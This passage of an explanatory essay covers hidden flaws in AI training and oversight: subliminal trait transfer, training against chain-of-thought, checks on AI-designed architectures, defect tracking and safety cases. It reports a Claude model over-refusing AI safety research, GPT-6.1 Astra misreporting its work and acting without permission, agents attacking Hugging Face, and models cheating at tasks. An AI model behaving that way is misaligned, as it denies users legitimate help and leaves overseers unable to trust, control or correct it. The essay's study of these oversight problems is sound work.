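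The answer is positive because it is the square of the output change, 5². A square can't be negative, so the student's first step always goes partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs. If a liking for pandas depends mainly on the first weight, the student picks up some of that liking by imitating an output that has nothing to do with pandas.

If the student had started with different weights, changing the same weight might affect its output differently. Suppose raising the student's first weight lowers the output, so that its own table is (−2, 1). To raise the output by 5, the student would take a step proportional to (−10, 5). The sum would then be 3 × (−10) + (−1) × 5 = −35, so the student would move away from the teacher.

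Experiments support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen students trained on numbers from another model, OLMo. After training on a dog-loving teacher's lists, the students named dogs in 5.2% of answers, down from 10.1%. The results for cats and tigers were also at or below their levels before training. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a shared start was a strict prerequisite in small image-recognition networks.

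The theorem's guarantee does not extend to later steps, because J changes as the student's weights change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over a whole training run. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned to copy the spare outputs, with only images of random noise as input.

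Over 100 repetitions, the student recognised an average of 55% of real digits, although it had never trained on one. The researchers then removed from each training step the part that would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. In the unaltered runs, 78% of the steps had pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The effect came from the accumulation of these steps, each of which would have looked irrelevant on its own.

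### How far the effect reaches

Subliminal learning does not always happen when one model trains on another's output. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral. Some of their Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, including students whose teachers favoured the elephant or the dog. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares 30 traits and also reports large differences between them.

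Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. If this holds generally, a developer that trains whole models has less reason to worry about the effect. But Kitkana and Arora trained all the weights of their small network and still saw a strong effect, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

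Results for Llama 3.1 conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no effect, while Hadley and Gultepe's students named the teacher's preferred animal almost every time when the teacher had been instructed to prefer it. Hadley and Gultepe collected three times as many lists and searched for the best training settings, which may explain the difference. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that transfer grows with the amount of data, and that repeating a small collection works much less well.

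The experiments show that reading AI-made data cannot rule out the transfer of hidden traits, but they don't show that such transfer is routine in commercial training. A developer can reduce the risk without finding a suspicious list, for example by using a teacher from an unrelated model family. It can also have another model paraphrase text data, since Hadley and Gultepe cite evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal. Both precautions require the developer to know which model produced which data.

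Researchers are also developing tests for whole collections of training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing how different datasets change a student model and looking for a change they share. This method can miss a trait that takes a different form in each dataset. It also doesn't establish that a shared change is a trait, so someone still has to find out what the change does.

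### A bad habit from good examples

A flaw can also arise from something as ordinary as an imbalance between training datasets. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a Claude model that refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets, which had taught the model to refuse requests written in a certain style. It corrected the balance without adding any examples about safety research.

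Suppose a training set contains 1,000 requests written like formal technical instructions. Each is paired with the right response, which is a refusal for the 900 dangerous requests and help for the other 100. A reviewer who checks the examples one by one will approve all 1,000. But a model trained on them may learn that formal technical requests are usually dangerous and start refusing harmless ones.

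A simple count of refusals by request style would reveal this problem. If only 20% of requests in other styles called for a refusal, the 90% for formal requests would stand out. But someone has to choose the right category to count, as with the pages discarded by the Hindi filter. Anthropic had to show that the style of a request affected refusals before it knew which balance to correct.

### A training error that affected three models

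In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and a program called the reward code scores each attempt. Models such as Claude usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic tries to keep that reasoning away from the reward code, because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to write reasoning that scores well. The reasoning would then be a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

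In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes (single attempts at a task). The error occurred in three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

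Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In describing the error, the company also does not state how it found the error or whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code. The case shows that a mistake can persist through the training of several models, but it is not evidence that AI-written training code is worse than human code.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic could have caught the error with little effort. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of the reward code's input. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, the chance of finding at least one is more than 99.9% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). But the inspector would have to know that the reward code shouldn't receive reasoning. Redwood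 also acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

Sampling would not have worked for an earlier error in Opus 4.6. The error exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of cases, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected case. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in an attempt and checking whether the score changes. A developer could run this test automatically on every kind of task before training, without relying on chance to find an affected case.

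Someone who knew the rule and looked in the right place could see this flaw, unlike a preference hidden in numbers. But as with the Hindi filter, correcting the code does not repair a model that has already trained with the flawed version. The effects could also spread, because Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on transcripts from earlier models. Redwood warns that later models could inherit reasoning habits this way.

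### How researchers checked AI-designed models

AI systems can also propose changes to a model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns its input into output. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented ASI-Arch, which proposes a design, tests it and uses the result to propose another. They applied it to linear attention. A standard language model compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles, but the memory can lose details.

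ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues call state of the art. They report that the best one's gain over DeltaNet, a human design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another human design.

Nobody could have confirmed this by reading 105 descriptions, because only experiments can show whether a design works well. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same totals, describes the checks. The 105 designs had beaten DeltaNet in a verification phase, and the researchers chose five of them for larger tests. They also checked that the designs could not use later words to predict earlier ones. A model that has access to the next word during training will predict it very accurately, then fail in use, when that word does not exist yet.

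Some of these designs may have won by luck, as the best of 20 runs can. If none of the 1,773 designs had been better than DeltaNet but each had a 5% chance of beating it in a noisy test, about 89 would have done so. The 105 winning designs weren't necessarily flukes, but larger tests of five of them provide little evidence about the other 100.

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a more recent search that evaluated 63 designs. The researchers trained the highest-scoring design and three existing ones again with about 1.3 billion parameters. They report that the highest-scoring design remained effective at this size.

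Google's AlphaEvolve improves programs by generating and testing many versions. It has produced about 2,500 designs for probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the researchers typically ran a small search first, then investigated why its results on separate data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising, before running a larger search. They used several training runs to evaluate each design.

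Checks of this kind can find some flaws early, but others need a larger model or longer use:

| Possible flaw in a new design | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| It uses later words during training | Change a later word and see whether earlier predictions change |
| It won through a lucky run | Repeat the training several times |
| It loses details in long documents | Test it on documents as long as those people will use |
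| Its advantage shrinks as models grow | Train it at several sizes |
| Training becomes unstable after many weeks | Run it for a similar length of time |
| It handles an untested language badly | Add that language to the tests, or wait for complaints |

Suppose a new design makes 5% fewer errors than the old one at 1.3 billion parameters. Each time the model doubles in size, the old design's errors fall by 10% and the new design's by 9%. After two doublings, the new design's lead is down to about 3%. After five, at about 42 billion parameters, the old design is slightly better. A team that tested several sizes could see the lead shrinking and stop before training the largest model. But it can't be sure how a design will perform at that size without paying for the training run that the tests were meant to help it decide on.

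### What testing can replace

This is still far more testing than most decisions about people get. A bank does not run a loan refusal 20 times or ask outside experts to examine it. Anthropic's *System Card* covers tests of Mythos Preview's knowledge of biology, hacking skills and behaviour, and outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model. Before training, Anthropic also checked the tasks and fixed many faulty ones. When it tried part of its training monitor on known examples of models cheating at tasks, that part detected about 90% of them.

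When a question has a measurable answer, testing can replace a reviewer's opinion and usually improves on it. For example, if the question is whether a new design predicts text better, comparing repeated runs is more reliable than asking an engineer to read the code. A developer can also repeat the same tests on every new version, whereas a reviewer who reads hundreds of versions may get tired.

But people still have to choose what to test and under which conditions. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. At one setting, the students named wolves in 50% of answers with the instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. A tester who left out the instruction could easily conclude that the training had little effect.

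More tests do not fully solve this. Before allowing widespread internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review for the first time, and the model passed. Anthropic nevertheless reports that the most concerning behaviour it saw in early versions of the model appeared when staff used it for complex work, not in evaluations.

A test result also doesn't identify the cause. If a student model trained on 10,000 lists of numbers starts to praise one politician, the developer knows that something is wrong with the model, but can't tell which lists to delete when none looks suspicious. The developer then has to discard the whole collection and retrain from an earlier copy of the model, which requires having kept that copy and recorded which data went into the training.

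## Duties that continue after a change is approved

A developer has to start keeping earlier copies of a model before anyone knows that one will be needed. Duties like this continue after a change is approved, so they don't depend on what a reviewer could see at the time of approval.

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research broadly enough to include duties that continue after approval. They say people have oversight to the extent that they understand the research process and use that understanding to control it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. AI can widen this gap by producing so much work, but it can also narrow it, because a company can monitor an agent continuously, which few employees would accept.

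### Recording what happened to each change

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D automation. The one that tracks the oversight gap most directly is called "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". A company takes random samples of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how an AI monitored a training run. For each item it records:

- whether a person reviewed it, and what kind of review this was;
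- how much AI systems helped with the review;
- what defects it had;
- when somebody discovered each defect: during review, after review but before production, or after production;
- how severe each defect was.

The company then reports what share of the work had defects and how long it took to find them. It breaks the results down by severity and level of oversight.

The entry for the data filter would show that one engineer read the change and that a severe defect was found about ten weeks after the merge. One such entry proves little, but if five of the next 20 severe defects also involved text-processing code with English-only tests, the company would know which tests to add.

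The breakdown by severity prevents trivial defects from hiding serious ones. Suppose review misses 38 misleading variable names and two errors that spoil a training run. If better naming rules cut the total from 40 to 20, the total looks much better even when both serious errors are still getting through.

Comparing results across levels of oversight takes more care. If closely reviewed changes have more defects than lightly reviewed ones, this may be because engineers read the hardest changes most closely. A company could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning some routine changes to close or light review. Proposals for graduated code review currently lack this kind of evidence.

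Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of their proposal as low to moderate, and think it would take more effort than any other metric they recommend to companies for tracking oversight. One problem is that people and AI often write different parts of the same change, so the company needs a way to label who wrote what.

Companies also have to decide what counts as a defect. This is fairly straightforward for code, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a scientific paper is defective, and its faults may emerge long after publication. When an AI-written paper concludes from a few failed attempts that no method can work, one company might record a defect and another a difference of opinion. Companies may also use "human review" for anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit, which makes their figures hard to compare.

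The records also contain only the defects that somebody found. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors. If so, the records would understate the defects in AI-written code.

### Why an early count makes review look better

Suppose a team merges 1,000 AI-written changes in January. Review catches 60 defects beforehand and misses 40, which come to light over the following year:

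| Time since merging | Escaped defects found so far | All defects found so far | Apparent escape rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 days | 10 | 70 | 14% |
| 6 months | 25 | 85 | 29% |
| 1 year | 40 | 100 | 40% |

After 30 days, the team knows of 70 defects, 10 of which escaped review. It could easily conclude that its reviewers catch 86% of defects, when they catch 60%.

The mistake gets worse if the team compares changes of different ages. The following January, it might compare 40% for changes merged a year earlier with 14% for December's and announce that review has improved greatly, although review has stayed the same. It should compare both groups 30 days after merging, or wait until both are a year old.

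The team could also use its past records to correct the early figure. If only a quarter of escaped defects usually surface within 30 days, the 10 it has found suggest a total of about 40. Insurers make a similar correction for accidents that customers have not yet reported. The correction works only if the delay before defects surface stays the same. If a new coding agent makes subtler mistakes that take longer to surface, 10 early defects might mean 60 or 80 in total.

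Even the one-year figure can be too low. If another 20 defects are never found, review caught 60 of 120 and the true escape rate is 50%.

A faster method is to re-examine a sample of the merged code. After 30 days, the team could give specialists a random 200 of the 1,000 changes, which would contain about eight of the 40 escaped defects. If the specialists found six, the team could estimate that at least 30 had escaped overall. Adding the 60 that review caught gives an escape rate of 33%, much closer to the true 40% than 14% is.

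A month of use also makes more errors visible. The specialists can see which pages the data filter discarded, while the engineer who approved it had only the code and some test results. But the specialists would still have to sort the discarded pages by language, and rereading 10,000 harmless-looking lists of numbers would reveal no more than the first reading did.

### Repairing vulnerabilities in products already sold

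Some laws already impose duties on software makers long after a reviewer has approved the code. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware products together with the remote data processing they depend on. Its duties apply when a company supplies such a product on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even if the product is free.

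The manufacturer must then deal with vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit, throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. It must test the product's security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and report any it finds in someone else's component to whoever maintains that component. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, the manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it.

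According to EU Monitor's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the law's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main requirements will apply from 11 December 2027.

Suppose a firm sells an accounting program containing a command like the one Copilot added to hysteria2, and a later change makes the command dangerous by inserting users' own text into it. Although both changes passed review, the firm still has to repair the program for all its customers, regardless of who wrote the code or how carefully anyone read it. A five-year support period is also longer than GitHub's estimate of how long a typical vulnerability goes undetected.

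The Act would not cover the data filter, because the developer keeps the script for its own use and because discarding Hindi pages gives an attacker nothing to exploit. If the developer later sells an app that uses the model, it has to deal with the app's vulnerabilities, including any that began with a mistake in training, but the model's poor Hindi would not count as a vulnerability.

The AI Act's post-market monitoring is broader in one respect, because it is not limited to security, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

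### Paying for damage from a defective product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage that their defective products cause. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Software counts as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers.

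A claim under the directive requires a defective product, damage to a person and a causal link between them. The damage can be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), harm to property or loss of data, but the directive excludes property and data that people use only for work. Purely financial loss is not enough, nor is discrimination by itself. The woman whose bank wrongly refused her a loan would therefore have no claim under this directive, even if she could prove that an agent's mistake caused the refusal.

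Suppose a Hindi speaker in Vienna asks a health app how much of a medicine to take. The underlying model is bad at Hindi, so the app recommends ten times the right dose and she is hospitalized. She has suffered an injury and can argue that the app was defective. She wouldn't have to discover the data filter, because the directive concerns the safety of the product, not the quality of the code review.

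Proving even this much about an AI product can be hard. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with evidence problems specific to AI.

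A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. But *EU product liability directive 101 chart* notes an exception for certain causes within the manufacturer's control, including software updates. If an agent writes a faulty update for a heating controller and the house floods, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the controller had no defect when it was sold.

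Code that a company uses only internally is less clearly outside this directive than outside the Cyber Resilience Act, because a company can "put into service" a product it never sells. The requirement of damage is a bigger obstacle to liability. A script that discards web pages or exaggerates a training method's score doesn't injure anyone directly, and a model that writes clumsy Hindi causes no damage that the directive recognises.

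The directive gives the developer a financial reason to look for errors that could eventually hurt somebody. But it doesn't require the developer to look, and paying the woman in Vienna would not repair the model.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Neither law requires a developer to show that its research process is sound before it trains the next model. OpenAI has proposed such a requirement for reinforcement learning runs on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any such run continues.

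OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a company would also have to explain why a model is safe enough to train.

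A safety case typically breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. One of the smaller claims might be that the programs that score a model never see its written reasoning. Anthropic accidentally broke this rule, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines include it. The training team could support the claim with the test that Redwood suggested, which changes only the reasoning and checks that the score stays the same. Anyone reading the safety case could then ask whether the team had run the test on every kind of task.

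OpenAI wants to make someone responsible for that question. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, a Chinese news report, a person from another team would look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk independently, and write a dissent. The training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom could veto the run.

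The duties would continue during training. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. If a new problem, such as a newly discovered security hole, might invalidate the safety case, the company would start a plan to pause every affected run. The second rule is especially useful for latent flaws because approval remains valid only while its assumptions hold. The developer of the Hindi model would have had to stop training as soon as it learned that a filter had removed much of the training data, even though somebody had approved the run.

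That comparison overstates the case for the proposal, however. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, while the filter selected web pages for an earlier stage of training. OpenAI is also mainly concerned with models that deceive people or escape their test environments, after its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Ordinary programming errors matter in such a safety case mostly when they weaken a safeguard.

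OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. Such a list is also weak against latent flaws, because a team is unlikely to include an error that nobody has imagined.

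According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. This resembles Green's institutional oversight, except that OpenAI's own leaders give the approval. The rule is company policy, so OpenAI can change it and other developers don't have to follow it.

### Research decisions that suit sign-off

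The leaders' veto is itself a form of review and override, and it works well for some research decisions. Chan and colleagues propose a separate metric for how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing computing power among teams, or deploying a model.

Whenever a company made such a decision, the people involved would answer a short survey on whether an AI had suggested the options, analysed the data, drafted the decision memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They would also report how crucial the AI's contribution was and what human oversight it had received. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the survey to companies' existing approvals, such as training-run sign-offs.

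Sign-off suits a large training run because the launch is a single, clear decision that a company makes only occasionally. If a developer launches four large runs a year and five senior people spend three days examining each, the reviews take 60 person-days a year. The ten code reviewers with 418 pull requests a week would spend about that long in just over two weeks, at 30 minutes per change. An override also works for a training run, because refusing to launch it saves the whole cost of training and stopping it halfway saves part of that cost.

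The approvers can't read every line of code the run depends on, but they can ask for checks on the code's combined effect. For the Hindi model, the developer could compare the new page collection with the one it used for the previous model. If the number of Hindi pages had fallen from two million to 300,000, somebody would investigate before training began. This comparison would cover every filter change since the previous run, and nobody would need to know which one caused the drop.

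Without such evidence, the sign-off could be as weak as the original code review. A chief scientist who saw only the total page count would also have approved the run.

Sign-off also works well for a model's release, because the company can test the finished model first. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report described by thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base model, so cancelling the release did not waste all the earlier work.

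If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw it later. Approval beforehand is much more important when the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, because it can't get the copies back.

Dividing computing power among teams is a less suitable case. The decision is clear, and managers can change it the next month, but they may never learn whether a project that got too little would have succeeded with more.

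Chan and colleagues note that the survey has weaknesses too. Researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations, and their answers don't show whether the decision was good. Chan and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of what AI systems are allowed to do and how much human approval each action needs. A company might let agents edit internal tools without approval but require it before they start a large training run. Such a list is easier to produce than retrospectives, but it may not match actual practice if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

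### Harm that nobody can reverse

Tracking defects is of little use against a mistake whose first effect is a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics measure things that have already happened, and that intervening may be much harder once the figures look worrying.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left the company, makes a similar argument about the whole industry. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he believes that once AI agents act autonomously, developers can't rely on fixing problems as they appear. He wants AI laboratories to have layers of backup protection like those in nuclear power plants and busy airports.

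This is a good reason to keep approval and strict limits for irreversible actions. It is a weaker argument against later checks in general, since most defects in code and experiments are less serious and some companies can detect certain problems very quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the alert is about a likely serious security violation and the responsible teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity.

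Such monitoring works for an agent visibly trying to reach a forbidden website, but it wouldn't detect a shortage of Hindi pages. For flaws that take longer to discover, a company can limit the damage by releasing a product gradually. Suppose a flaw harms someone in one of every 10,000 uses, and the company needs a week to notice it. With a million uses a day, the flaw would harm about 700 people before the company noticed. Releasing the product to 1% of users first would reduce that number to about seven. That is a large improvement if the harm is a lost file, but not if a single case could be disastrous.

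### The cost of keeping track

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The company's stricter security standards have also caused substantial costs and delays. These figures are only a rough guide to the resources needed to track defects, because OpenAI's system checks agents' activity continuously for dangerous behaviour, whereas a retrospective can use a sample.

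Suppose a developer with 500 engineers follows 200 changes a month. Record-keeping takes half an hour per change, and specialists re-examine 50 of the changes, spending four hours on each one. The total is 300 hours a month, or the work of about two full-time engineers. The developer would also have to build the labelling system and train people to classify defects consistently.

A sample of 200 changes gives only a rough answer. If eight were flawed, the true rate for all the developer's changes could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%. A large developer could combine several months of results, but a small one might never have enough changes to compare two kinds of review. It could still learn by tracing its few serious defects back to the changes that caused them.

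### Who checks the figures

Companies would collect most of these data themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate how much they have automated for fear of government intervention, and that retrospectives could reveal embarrassing weaknesses in their oversight.

A developer can report a low escape rate without lying, simply by ending its search for defects early. Suppose two developers have identical code and the same 40 escaped defects. One looks for a year and reports an escape rate of 40%, while the other stops after 30 days and reports 14%. If regulators or customers rewarded the lower number, they would discourage developers from looking for their own mistakes. The figures are comparable only if both developers use the same definitions and follow their changes for the same length of time.

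Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or collect some of the data themselves with standard methods. They also recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. They include the survey on high-stakes decisions, but not the retrospectives, among the most promising candidates for such reports.

OpenAI has started to give outsiders more access. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can receive source code, training data, unfinished models and information from staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports.

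OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

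The first assessments cover alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend, and the safeguards around the models. They do not count escaped defects, but an outsider would need the same access to source code and training data to check such a count. The outsider would also have to choose the sample of merged changes, because a company choosing its own could leave out changes it already suspected.
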